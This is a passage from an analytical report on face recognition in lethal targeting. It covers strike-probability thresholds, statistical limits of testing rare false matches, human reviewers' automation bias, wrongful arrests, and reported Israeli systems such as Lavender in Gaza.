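which is too low even for *L* = 100*B*. An adversary can make such a failure more likely. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) describes methods for defeating battlefield sensors as advancing in lockstep with the sensors. Operators who act only on the highest probabilities will also tend to pick cases where the system has overestimated.

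Operators need more than the average probability to decide whether to fire now or test first. Suppose *L* = 10*B*, and the true probability is equally likely to be 90% or 100%. The average is 95%, so the expected value of firing now is 0.45*B*, as before. If a further test could show which figure was right, the operators would fire only at 100%, and the expected value would rise to 0.5*B*. Doubt about the calibration therefore favors testing before acting, for the same reason that Henry's planner should not rely on averages.

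There may also be a moral reason to give extra weight to the worst outcome. Lazar suggests that people should be more averse to risk when the worst case is very bad. He also reports, but is unsure about, the philosopher Lara Buchak's proposal to defer to the most risk-averse of the people affected, within reason. A simple cautious rule would be to fire only if the lowest plausible estimate exceeds the required probability. If the best estimate was 99.5% but the evidence was also consistent with 97%, that rule would forbid a strike at *L* = 100*B*.

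A dislike of vague probabilities can favour either action or restraint. Lazar describes a soldier who knows that his friends will be in danger but cannot tell whether their war is just. Giving more weight to what he knows clearly might lead him to fight. In the drone's case, the clearest fact is that a strike would probably kill the man on the screen. His identity and the harm he might do later are uncertain, so the same approach favours waiting.

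### Why the mathematics gives no single number

The formula converts a judgement about harms into a probability, but people must still make that judgement. They can reasonably disagree about how much worse it is to kill an innocent man than to fail to save one, and about how much danger X poses. The answer also depends on how much time is available and how good the next look would be. Whether anyone could show that a system reaches 0.999 is a separate question.

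Suppose two commanders agree that a man is 97% likely to be both X and a lawful target, and neither can get another look. Both correctly calculate how sure they must be to strike, but they weigh the possible errors differently. One thinks a wrong killing would be 20 times as bad as letting X escape, which requires being 95.2% sure, and orders the strike. The other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, which requires being 99.0% sure, and holds fire.

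## What testing can prove about rare errors

A commander who demands 99.9% certainty needs evidence that the system's errors are that rare. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases will usually not appear in a test of 1,000, so a test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. The main international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), includes a formula called the rule of three for how much a test without errors proves.

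### The rule of three

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rule finds the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the true error rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of tests with *n* trials would be error-free. When a test has no errors, testers therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

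| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1.5 million | 4.5 million |

The last row is roughly the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at which 99% of alarms in the crowd of 10,000 would be correct. At an FPIR of 1 in 10,000 and a miss rate of 32%, only about 40% would be correct.

A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so 30,000 trials with one error show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. Good systems can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A system with a true rate of 1 in 30,000, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000.

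Measuring an error rate takes more trials than showing that it is below a limit. ISO/IEC gives a rule of 30, under which testers who have observed 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, observing 30 errors takes about 300,000 trials.

The rule of three also applies to stated probabilities. To show that claims given a 99.9% probability are right that often, a tester needs about 3,000 independent claims at that level, all of them correct. Most searches produce no such claim, so the test would need far more than 3,000 searches.

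### A limit for every condition

Suppose the drone may meet eight image conditions and five population groups, which makes 40 combinations. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each combination takes 40 × 30,000, or 1.2 million, error-free trials. If the tester instead spreads 30,000 trials evenly, each combination gets 750. Without any errors, these trials can still show that the average error rate is below 1 in 10,000, but they can only show that the rate for any one combination is below 1 in 250, a limit 40 times higher.

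Suppliers should not be allowed to choose which combinations to claim after seeing the test results. If a system's true error rate were exactly at the limit in all 40 combinations, about two would pass by chance.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that real-world weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions can easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. The rule of three can still apply, because its bound depends on the number of trials, not the number of possible conditions. If testers could draw 30,000 cases at random from the system's future use and found no errors, they could put an upper bound on its average error rate however varied those cases were. But they can't draw that sample, because the battles in which the system will be used haven't happened yet.

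### Why trials count by person

False matches tend to recur on the same person, so a hundred frames of one stranger are not a hundred independent trials. Error rates also differ between people. Biometric testers use "goats" for people a system often fails to recognise, "lambs" for people whose stored images attract false matches, and "wolves" for people who often match others.

ISO/IEC gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty when *n* people each make *m* attempts:

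variance = [ (Σ aᵢ²) / (m²n) − p² ] / (n − 1).

Here *aᵢ* is the number of misses for person *i*, and *p* is the overall miss rate. Suppose 1,000 listed people each walk past the camera ten times, and the system misses 100 of the 10,000 passes, or 1%. If it misses 100 different people once each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. If it misses the same ten people on all ten passes, the interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%, the same as if each person had walked past only once.

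Repeated passes by the same volunteer are still worth filming. They take little extra effort once the volunteer is there and show whether errors cluster in a few people, but they cannot replace more volunteers.

*Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* describes a collection of 3,450 hours of video, or about 310 million frames at 25 frames a second. If a system made no errors on those frames, a tester who counted each one as a trial could claim an error rate below 1 in 100 million. But the outdoor footage shows only 1,173 people, and counting each person as a trial would support a limit of about 0.26%.

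Liu and colleagues tested FarSight on 424 people. Even if none of them had caused an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would have been 3/424, or about 0.7%. A false alarm rate that high would mean about 70 false alarms in the crowd of 10,000.

Comparing people in pairs gives more information, but not in proportion to the number of pairs. With 424 people there are 89,676 pairs. If they were all independent, a test with no false matches would show that the false match rate is below about 1 in 30,000. But only 212 pairs can be formed without using anyone twice, and that number supports a limit of 1.4%. The limit supported by all the pairs together lies between these two. ISO/IEC says that comparing everyone with everyone reduces the uncertainty even though the pairs overlap.

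The overlap between comparisons matters most when the danger comes from unusual people. If one person in 1,000 is a "wolf", someone the system often mistakes for other people, a sample of 424 people has a 65% chance of containing none. In that case, no number of comparisons within the sample can reveal the problem.

Testers can estimate the effect of the overlap by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw people at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the error rate each time. This works poorly for the rarest errors, since a test with no errors gives a rate of zero in every draw.

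In a watchlist test, each unlisted person searched can count as one trial, so 30,000 trials need 30,000 people. The result holds for that watchlist, but a new list may contain more "lambs", which are listed people whom others are easily mistaken for.

### What the field adds

A larger test reduces random error but does not correct for differences between the test and the field. ISO/IEC warns that the rules of 3 and 30 overstate confidence even within a test, and that bias in the choice of people or surroundings eventually outweighs any gain from more trials.

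A different lens, sensor or video format changes the images a network receives, and engineers may compress the network so it can run on a drone's computer. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to consider the effects of compression and to plan new evaluations when sensors or data feeds change.

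In a test, the time between the gallery photograph and the probe should match the intended use. In the later BRIAR collections, volunteers posed for portraits and performed the outdoor activities in the same session, which lasted up to four hours. A test that compares these images leaves out ageing almost entirely, whereas a watchlist portrait may be ten years old.

Mistakes in data collection, such as wrong labels, can easily outnumber a system's own errors. In a test of 30,000 people, three wrong labels could produce an apparent error rate of 1 in 10,000. To find such mistakes, the BRIAR team looked for records that put one volunteer in two places at once, and annotators checked the first and last frames of each track. Re-examining only the apparent errors would bias the results, because it would remove wrong labels that count against the system and keep any that hide its mistakes.

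A real watchlist is harder to check. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) note in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that developers can build reference databases from field intelligence and social networks, where there may be no volunteer to confirm who is in the picture.

**Deception.** Conn and colleagues point out that people may respond to a recognition weapon with disguise, camouflage or decoys. The rule of three does not apply here, because an adversary chooses the conditions instead of meeting them at random. If a certain scarf defeats the software but only one volunteer in 10,000 wears it, the weakness will barely change the measured error rate, yet a whole armed group could wear that scarf the next day. Testers can try known tricks, and the Department of Defense manual requires tests of evasion and poisoned training data. These tests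 give no error rate for tricks nobody has tried.

Testers know who their volunteers are. In real use, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) warn in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, true identity is difficult to establish and results are generally not repeatable. Identity is even harder to establish after a strike, because the body may be out of reach or unrecognisable, and the people who ordered the strike may have no evidence of identity except the match itself.

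Someone killed because of a false match cannot contest it, and even when the person survives, the error can take years to expose. The Federation of American Scientists describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom US police arrested after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail, and it took two years to clear his name.

### Biometric testing standards

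Mansfield and Wayman's 2002 guidelines included the rules of 3 and 30, and the ISO/IEC 19795 series now covers the same topics. The 2021 edition of Part 1 is due for replacement. A draft third edition, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2026), appeared in June and was open for public comment until 15 September.

Part 1 requires testers to estimate the uncertainty of their results, but its reporting table lists that estimate as optional. A report can therefore follow the standard and omit the estimate, leaving readers to work out how much a low error rate proves.

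ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024) is the standard for testing differences between groups. The test plan must state the target sample size and the reasons for the choice of people, and testers must report any departure from operating conditions. They should not infer a person's group from the face image under test, since a distorted picture could then affect both the grouping and the match. Part 10 leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. ISO/IEC began revising it in January 2025, three months after publication.

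The guidance on systems already in use is much older. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 6* (2012) covers operational testing, including the data that a working system may keep for monitoring. ISO/IEC started a revision in March 2026.

Synthetic faces could make large tests cheaper, but testers can't treat a million generated faces as a sample of a million people from a district. Part 1 requires testers to report synthetic and real results separately. An ISO/IEC working-group draft, *Applicability Evaluation Methodology for Performance Testing and Reporting with Synthetic Biometric Samples*, covers when such images are suitable for a test.

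### Testing AI-enabled weapons

Published US defence guidance sets strong procedures for testing. Under the 2024 manual, independent test data must share nothing with the training data, and testers must withhold them from developers. The rule of three depends on this separation, because an error-free result proves little if developers have already used the same people to fix the software. The test data must also resemble operating conditions, include unfamiliar examples and grow over time.

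The manual sets no sample size or confidence level. It also excludes generative AI, so it may not cover restoration software that generates facial detail before the comparison.

The 2025 guidebook warns that testing only in ideal conditions overestimates what a system can do. It says no single method gives enough evidence, and recommends combining simulation, mathematical checks and live trials into one argument for the system's safety. Simulation can cover trillions of scenarios, which is useful for finding failures in navigation or control. It is less useful for setting an upper limit on the false match rate, unless the simulated faces resemble one another as often as real ones do.

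The guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it may not cover software that only puts a name on an operator's screen, even if the operator then fires. A companion guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), covers AI systems more broadly and calls for testing whether users trust a system too much or too little.

### What a test report would have to contain

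To support a claim such as "at dusk, from 300 metres, the FPIR is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence", a report would need to give:

- the exact software version, camera, threshold and abstention rules
- the size and make-up of the watchlist, and the age and quality of its photographs
- how many different people the testers filmed, how they chose them, and how closely they resemble the people in the area of use, including relatives of listed men
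- the number of people, passes and errors in that condition, with the upper limit calculated by person
- every case in which the software found no face or declined to answer, and every case the testers excluded
- how they confirmed identities, and how many labels they corrected
- the stopping rule they set in advance, and the results of earlier tests that the system failed
- the known differences between the test and the intended use

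The report would also need to include a miss rate with its own lower and upper limits, because the probability that an alarm is right depends on both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. An operator could not rely on the claim outside the stated condition. If the testers worked at 300 metres and the drone films from 600, the limit on the error rate at 600 metres is unknown.

### What monitoring can recover

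Monitoring after deployment can reveal some changes even when no one knows the true identities. If the crowd of 10,000 sets off 200 alarms instead of the expected 100, something has probably changed, such as the camera, the people or the watchlist. A rise in abstentions or a fall in image quality is also a warning. The 2024 manual requires timely detection of such drift and support for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

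Operators can also measure the miss rate under current conditions by putting colleagues' portraits on a test list and having those colleagues walk past the camera. If they save the footage, they can test new software on old cases. They cannot assume that the old version's error-free record applies to the new one, because an update may introduce new errors.

Without such planted cases, misses usually go undetected, since nobody knows that a listed man walked by. False alarms are easier to find, but only if an organisation can check them safely and does so. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 and wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl after one bad match. Regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

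Records of strikes are the least reliable. Suppose investigators establish who died in 20 of 100 strikes and find one mistake. The error rate among the checked strikes is 5%, but the rate for all 100 could be from 1% to 81%. Counting the 80 unresolved strikes as correct would give the 1% figure.

Even with perfect investigations, it would take about 3,000 strikes verified as free of mistakes to show that fewer than 0.1% of strikes kill the wrong person.

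## What a human check adds

Tests of a recognition system usually measure the software alone, but in practice a person often has to approve the match before anyone acts on it. Guidelines for US police call this review "arguably the most important" step, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025). The drone's operators would similarly compare the man on their screen with the portrait filed under X's name.

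### How well people match strangers' faces

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but comparing two pictures of a stranger is much harder. In a 1999 experiment by Bruce and colleagues, viewers looked for a man in a line-up of ten sharp frontal photographs. The pictures were taken within minutes of each other, yet the viewers were wrong 30% of the time. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students, and officers with more experience were no more accurate.

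White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the results of real searches. Software compared each passport photograph with more than a million others, and reviewers saw the eight most similar faces. Half the lists contained the right person. Passport staff who check such lists every day were right 48.1% of the time. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail in suspected fraud cases, were right 69.1% of the time. The examiners missed the right person as often as everyone else did, but they picked a wrong face less often, which is more useful when a wrong match can lead to someone's death.

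Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues gave seven of them the same kind of candidate lists and a difficult test with pairs of photographs. The table adds the result for passport staff from the 2015 experiment.

| Group | Correct on pairs | Correct on lists of eight |
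|---|---|---|
| Students | 82% | 46% |
| Passport review staff | not tested | 48% |
| Forensic examiners | 90% | 69% |
| Super-recognisers | 97% | 76% |

The gap between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance, because both groups were small. *Selecting police super-recognisers* found a clearer gap when viewers had only two seconds, with super-recognisers far more accurate. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers' answers clustered towards high confidence. A reviewer's stated confidence therefore needs calibrating, just as a similarity score does.

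### Why a reviewer is not independent

The software chooses what the reviewer sees, and a search of a large database returns close lookalikes. White and colleagues think this is why people made more errors on the candidate lists in their study than on the 1999 line-ups, even when the right person was absent.

Better software can make the reviewer's task even harder. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reviewed candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. With lists from the newer, more accurate algorithms, reviewers were less likely to find the right person when he was on the list and less likely to reject the whole list when he was not. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) also finds that how well reviewers spot false positives depends on the algorithm and its security setting. An operator who does well with one product may therefore not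 do as well with its replacement.

The Federation of American Scientists points out that software tends to fail on difficult cases, where people fail too, and that people are generally less accurate with faces of another race. Operators from far away could therefore be least accurate with the local faces that the software confuses most. The 2015 experiment did not show this effect. Accuracy was slightly higher for non-Caucasian faces, perhaps because the gallery held fewer of them and the software could not find such close lookalikes.

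### How a displayed match sways people

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed participants pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different". Participants were less accurate when the label was wrong, even if they had been told to ignore the labels.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how often people revise their answers after seeing those of a simulated recognition system. The 129 participants, all members of the public, saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave their own answer before seeing the system's. They knew that the system was right on 92.3% of the pairs.

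Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer. The system alone would have been more accurate, because participants overruled many of its correct answers. After seeing its answer, they changed 1,513 wrong answers to right ones and 138 right answers to wrong ones. Those 138 came from the 774 decisions in which the system was wrong, so participants gave up a correct answer in 18% of the cases where their check was most needed. Participants who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been "definitely" sure. The faces disappeared before the system's answer came up, so participants could not look again, whereas a real reviewer might be able to.

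Telling people more about the system does not seem to solve the problem. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told participants that the software was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, and found no significant difference between the three conditions. In another experiment, they showed the similarity score next to the verdict. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point overall, but participants were no better at catching the software's errors.

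Seeing only a yes or no from the system may bias human checkers more than seeing a score. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people who saw only the yes or no leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The system in that study was always right, but no participant got every pair right.

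Background information can affect an examiner's choice more than a score does. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people acted as police examiners. Each compared a criminal's face with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the 98 as the most similar, but did not choose it more often than the others. In a second task, the researchers randomly assigned short biographies instead. Of the participants who chose someone, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, compared with 26% and 23% for the other two.

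The two tasks used different faces, so the effects of scores and biographies can be compared only loosely. In both tasks, most participants accused an innocent man, 74% in the first and 57% in the second. In the drone case, X's file is a biography of this kind, and an operator who has just read that X makes bombs may more readily mistake a stranger for X.

### Where the checks failed in wrongful arrests

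The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen. These cases show how human review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails because the counts leave out the false matches that reviewers caught.

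The examiner in the Robert Williams case had a poor video in which a shadow hid part of the thief's face, and wrongly chose Williams, the ninth of 243 candidates. Police had no witness, so they showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who then picked Williams from a set of photographs. This second check relied on the same footage as the first. Police also failed to investigate Williams's alibi.

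In Porcha Woodruff's case, the human check failed at the line-up, where the victim picked Woodruff, the lookalike that the search had found. Police then held her for 11 hours, even though she was pregnant and they had surveillance footage showing that the suspect was not.

In Christopher Gatlin's case, police should not have run the face recognition search, because the picture was too poor for a reliable identification. The witness check then failed because officers steered the injured security guard towards Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper.

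The Federation of American Scientists describes another case, in which a detective worked around what was in effect an abstention by the system. The surveillance picture was too poor to produce a result, so the detective, who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead.

Newer cases follow a similar pattern. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Lipps, a Tennessee woman, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Police had accused her of bank fraud in that state, where she had never been. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested over a bad cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.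 According to his complaint, under the department's own policy a match was already only a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case proceed, ruling that police cannot make arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

### When people catch what the machine misses

Supporters of human review can fairly blame these failures on sloppy police work. The Federation of American Scientists quotes one commentator who thinks a simple rule requiring additional confirmation "would probably do the trick". There is good evidence that skilled people can help, provided they judge the faces separately from the machine.

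Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, took ratings that 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, had already given to 84 pairs of faces, and averaged each person's ratings with a neural network's scores. The network alone had an AUROC of 0.947, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging helped even when the person was less accurate than the network, because their errors differed, as long as the person's AUROC was no more than 0.092 lower (at least 0.855). Most people below that level made the result worse. When the researchers averaged in only the people who were close enough, and otherwise used the network alone, the AUROC rose to 0.969.

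Phillips and colleagues tested the cut-off on the same people they used to find it, so they may have somewhat overstated the gain. Fewer reviewers would come close to the accuracy of a stronger network. An average over all pairs also gives little information about the rare, high-scoring false match that might lead to a strike.

Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, studied 270 Berlin police officers who had taken a set of laboratory tests and a police test that used real case images. The wrong answers in the police test were faces that an algorithm had falsely matched to the person shown. The 68 officers whom the laboratory tests classed as super-recognisers did better than their colleagues on all five parts of the police test, with the largest gap on the hardest part. Some people can therefore avoid mistakes that software makes. The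 laboratory tests also missed some officers who did very well on the police test. Ramon helped develop the police test. The study did not test officers and software working together.

When most alarms are false, most of the matches that even a good reviewer approves can be false too. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct matches and only 20% of false ones. In the crowd of 10,000, this would cut the false alarms from about 100 to 20. That is a large improvement, but only about 3% of the approved matches would be right.

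### What makes a check useful

**Hiding the machine's answer.** Stewart and Kukucka propose removing scores and biographies from the screen, shuffling the candidates and adding a second reviewer who does not know the first one's decision. They did not test these safeguards, but other experiments support them. In one they cite, fingerprint examiners more often declared a match for whichever print was at the top of the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Hua and colleagues cite another in which people followed a partner's mistaken "match", whether the partner was a computer or a human.

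Participants in Hua's experiment answered before seeing the machine's answer, then changed their minds. An organisation that asks for a person's answer first therefore also has to make that answer count in the decision. It could combine the answer with the machine's score by a fixed formula, as Phillips and colleagues did, or treat a "no" given before seeing the machine's answer as final.

A reviewer who sees only one portrait knows which person the system chose. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar faces of people known to be innocent. Picking one of them is a known error, so supervisors can measure how reliable the reviewer is. Some lists should leave out the suspect. The lists should also be short. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, in which professional examiners made more false identifications and fewer correct ones as the lists grew.

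More viewing time helped ordinary viewers modestly in Hua's experiment, where unaided accuracy was about 63% after two seconds and 68% after ten. Trained examiners seem to benefit more from extra time, but it cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

**Authority to refuse.** Participants in these experiments could say "no" without consequences. None of the experiments measured the pressure on a junior operator whose commander is waiting for an answer. Supervisors could plant known false matches in operators' ordinary work to find out whether operators ever refuse. This would also guard against the habit of answering "match". When Kokje and colleagues made only 5% or 10% of the pairs mismatches, participants leaned towards answering "match", though their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

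Individual scores in the 2015 study of passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so testing applicants for reviewer jobs could help a great deal. Training is a weaker remedy. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as small and inconsistent, and many users have no training. The two cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents using face recognition had completed formal training.

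The arrests give the best support for requiring evidence from another source. Osorio's location cleared him, and Woodruff's pregnancy should have cleared her at once. Police could have checked both facts before making an arrest, without being good at comparing faces. The drone's operators cannot question the man in the yard, so someone else has to supply the independent evidence before they fire.

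## Reported use of identity recognition in lethal targeting

News reports often use "AI targeting" for several kinds of software that do different jobs and make different mistakes.

| Task | Question it answers | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a named person | Is this man X? | Face recognition in Gaza |
| Scoring a person's status | How likely is X to belong to an armed group? | Lavender, an Israeli system |
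| Detecting objects or people | Is there a vehicle or a person in this picture? | Project Maven, a US programme |

There is evidence of all three in recent wars, but there appears to be no confirmed public case of an armed force killing someone because software matched a face to a name.

### Face recognition in Gaza

In March 2024, The New York Times revealed Israel's face recognition programme in Gaza, citing unnamed officials. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, the military first used it to search for the hostages Hamas had taken on 7 October 2023. After the ground offensive began, it increasingly used the programme to find people with ties to armed groups. The programme used Google Photos and software from the Israeli company Corsight. Three of the officials said they came forward because they thought the programme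 wasted time and resources.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of a Corsight product on British streets is weak evidence of how well Corsight's software worked in Gaza, where the people, the cameras and possibly the software version were different.

The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the programme could reportedly pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. It also cites a November 2023 report by the UN's humanitarian office that soldiers were ordering displaced people to show identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a face scan.

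Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarises a later New York Times investigation, reports that the system performed poorly on covered faces and that Israeli forces arrested and questioned people it had wrongly identified as suspects. OECD's *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian Detentions* (2024) records wrongful detention and physical abuse, but it draws on the same news coverage, so it is not independent confirmation. None of these accounts gives the number of faces the cameras scanned or the number of wrong matches.

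The best-known case is that of the poet Mosab Abu Toha. The New York Times reported that checkpoint cameras identified him in November 2023 and that a program found him on a list of wanted people. Soldiers called him by his full name, blindfolded him and took him for interrogation. He said he had no ties to Hamas and that they beat him before releasing him two days later. The software seems to have recognised him correctly. If this account is right, the mistake was in the list, and a more accurate face comparison would not have prevented his detention.

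### Lavender

Lavender reportedly scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar system. The book lists sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months among the features that could raise a rating.

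At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, a check that could not catch men the system had wrongly marked.

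The officers said that the air force usually bombed these men at home, and that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of the reporting on Lavender. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It says that the database is not a list of people eligible for attack and that nobody may identify a target from it alone. According to the IDF, an analyst has to examine the evidence, an authorised officer has to approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one.

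That last denial is hard to reconcile with a public presentation in February 2023, in which an Israeli officer, Unit 8200's head of data science and AI, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch examined the presentation and believes that the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology. Ynet, in its account of the New York Times investigation, also reported that Lavender helped predict who belonged to Hamas and select targets early in the war. The Times interviewed nine Israeli and US officials for that investigation.

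The evidence that Israel had a scoring system is therefore fairly strong. The figures of 37,000 names, 90% accuracy and 20 seconds are less certain, because they rest on +972 Magazine's unnamed sources. Those sources also disagree about timing. One said the army stopped bombing junior militants in large numbers within about two weeks of the war's start, while others said it approved the list only around then.

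The IDF's statement mostly describes its rules, whereas the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be partly true if officers treated a very short check as the required examination. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the number of targets Israel struck makes it more plausible that people did not examine each one thoroughly.

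### What a 10% error rate could mean

Of the selected people who were checked, a reported 10% turned out not to be affiliated with Hamas. This figure does not measure how often software confuses two faces.

The share of listed names that are wrong is different from the false positive rate, which is the share of people without ties to Hamas whom the system marks anyway. If Lavender had marked 10% of Gaza's residents by mistake, its list would have held about 230,000 wrong names. If instead 10% of its 37,000 names were wrong, it marked 3,700 people by mistake, or about 0.16% of residents without ties to Hamas. The military could then have said that the system correctly cleared more than 99.8% of civilians, despite those 3,700 errors.

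The estimate of 3,700 is uncertain. If 30 of 300 people in the sample were wrongly listed, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on the full list. This range assumes that the sample was representative of the list.

One officer said that the army also lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose that a list of 20,000 names was 90% accurate and that a lower threshold added 17,000 names that were 70% accurate. The list would then contain 7,100 errors, or 19%, even though the original accuracy check was correct for the first 20,000 names.

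A person could be "affiliated" with Hamas and still be a civilian, because Hamas ran Gaza's civil government as well as an armed wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. When the army defined operatives more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. If the people checking the sample had used the same broad definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

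Human Rights Watch says the tool in the presentation was trained on a set of suspected militants and a much larger set of unlabeled people. Without a test set of confirmed civilians, developers would have difficulty measuring how often the tool marks a civilian as a militant. A rating of 90 would not mean a 90% probability that the person is a militant unless someone had calibrated the ratings.

### How a face match could carry the list to a strike

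Face recognition could contribute to a strike at two stages. First, sightings of someone's face near a known militant could raise that person's score. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about real kinds of technology, includes face recognition cameras among the sources for such a score. Later, a match could tell operators that the man in their drone footage is on the list. RUSI argues that other intelligence should support an identification even when the software rates a match as almost certain.

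Nobody has shown that either happened with Lavender. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, infers from an Israeli commander's remarks that the military may have used face recognition as an input, but adds that the reporting is very limited and hard to verify.

The officers instead described a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a marked man entered his home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that tracks phones in this way. One officer said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to his son, older brother or another man, whom the air force then bombed. Comparing faces before the strike might have caught some of these errors, although a close relative's face might also have matched.

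A list of this length would make face recognition much less reliable. Suppose that all 37,000 people were on a face watchlist, which has not been reported, and that the false match rate was one in a million. Someone not on the list would then have a 3.6% chance of being matched to someone on it (the false positive identification rate). Among 10,000 residents chosen at random, about 161 would be on the list. Even if the system correctly matched all of them, it would also produce about 357 false matches. Allowing for the 10% of names that should not be on the list, only about 28% of the matches would point to someone who was both correctly recognised and affiliated with Hamas.

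An operator looking at one of those matches might see only a name and a high score. The match would appear to confirm that the list is right, but it adds no evidence that the person is a militant.

### Mistaken killings without face recognition

It would be unfair to judge face recognition against perfect human identification, because armed forces have killed the wrong people without it.

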